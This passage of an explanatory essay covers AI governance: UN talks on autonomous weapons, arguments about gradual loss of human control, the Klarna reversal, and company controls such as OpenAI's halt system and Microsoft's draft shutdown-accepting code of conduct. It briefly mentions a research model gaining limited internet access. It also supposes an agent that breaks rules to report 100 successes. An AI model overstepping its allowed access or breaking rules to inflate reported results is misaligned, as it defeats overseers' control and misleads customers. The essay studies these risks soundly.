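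They also acknowledge critics who think that inspections expose a country's weaknesses, or that arms control can make war more likely by upsetting the balance of power. Political conditions for arms control are also poor. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, the countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, agreed to draft international rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Government experts will write the text in 2027 and 2028, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The countries will not decide whether the rules should be legally binding until the experts have finished.

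All 128 members must agree, so any one can block a decision. The United States favoured voluntary rules, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Israel also opposed binding rules and that negotiators spent hours of the last night arguing over a few words.

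The drafters have earlier agreements to build on. The expert group adopted its previous report by consensus on 4 September, after three years of work, according to a UN transcript. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) also points out that the same convention banned blinding laser weapons before they were widely used. But armies lost little by accepting that ban, since they had many other ways to disable an enemy. They would give up much more with autonomous weapons, which have already caused alarm in the wars in Ukraine and Sudan.

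Some observers therefore want countries to consider negotiating outside the convention, where no single government could block a treaty. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in 1997. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the treaty because they fear Russia. A treaty can change what most countries do even if the strongest military powers don't join, but it is weakest where a member borders a hostile country that never joined.

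Even binding rules on autonomous weapons would leave out much of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. An army could have people make every decision to fire while AI planned its campaigns, managed its supplies and advised the government on whether to go to war.

### Keeping control without controlling AI

Chin and colleagues argue that people could keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without controlling AI directly. They propose that organisations use AI only as an adviser on long-term goals, and give it other work in small, reversible steps. A company would "promote" an AI system until it did worse than the people it had replaced, and then demote it. For individuals, they suggest public education similar to Australia's SunSmart campaign against skin cancer.

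The payments company Klarna is an example of how a company can reverse a shift from human workers to AI. Klarna reported that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, and it sharply slowed its hiring. Service quality then fell, especially in unusual cases. The chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far, and the company promised to hire people again.

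Klarna could reverse course because its customers were people who cared about good service, and because it could still find workers to hire. In accounts of gradual loss of control, neither condition is certain to hold. If most of a company's customers were other AI-run companies, they might not mind the loss of human staff. And if AI really did the job better and more cheaply, the company would never reach the point at which Chin and colleagues would demote the AI, even as its workers lost their bargaining power.

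The claim also has a physical limit. A sailor can hold a course without controlling the weather, but not in a strong enough storm. If self-sufficient machines were changing the air and water, people would have to stop those changes to survive, whether or not they could control the machines' goals. Chin and colleagues accept that AI could, in an extreme case, overwhelm every human system.

Many backup plans could also fail at once if they depend on the same supplier. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of the language-model services that businesses built into their own software. A hospital that planned to switch from one AI scheduling service to another during an outage might find the second one down too, because both relied on the same model.

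People can do without direct control of AI as long as they can notice a loss and have an alternative to return to. In that case, the most useful thing a government or company can do is keep those alternatives available, for instance by employing trained staff it seldom needs.

### What one company can do

AI developers have begun to adopt their own controls. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

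Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

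These measures may well keep a company from losing control of its own AI. But OpenAI's halt does not stop anyone else's models, so it is more like the pauses by individual trading firms during the flash crash than the exchange's halt, which stopped everyone at once. A company can withstand an 11-day halt, but if it stopped for a year, its customers would probably move to a competitor.

Microsoft's code could also lose it business. Suppose a customer sets 100 tasks, and ten of them can't be finished without breaking a rule. An agent that follows the code reports ten failures, while one that breaks the rules reports 100 successes. A customer who sees only those totals will choose the second agent.

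Companies could agree to the same limits, but competitors who agree to slow down or restrict their products may break competition law. They would probably need a government's permission, and foreign rivals could still refuse to join.

Governments could instead make whoever causes harm pay for it. Chin and colleagues mention a German ruling on Google's AI-written search summaries that makes a company liable for damage from false statements its AI generates. If courts applied the same principle to agents, an unscrupulous agent might cost its maker more than it earned. Liability would work best for harm with an identifiable victim and a clear cause. It would do much less to prevent a slow loss of bargaining power, since no single company causes that loss and nobody can sue for it.
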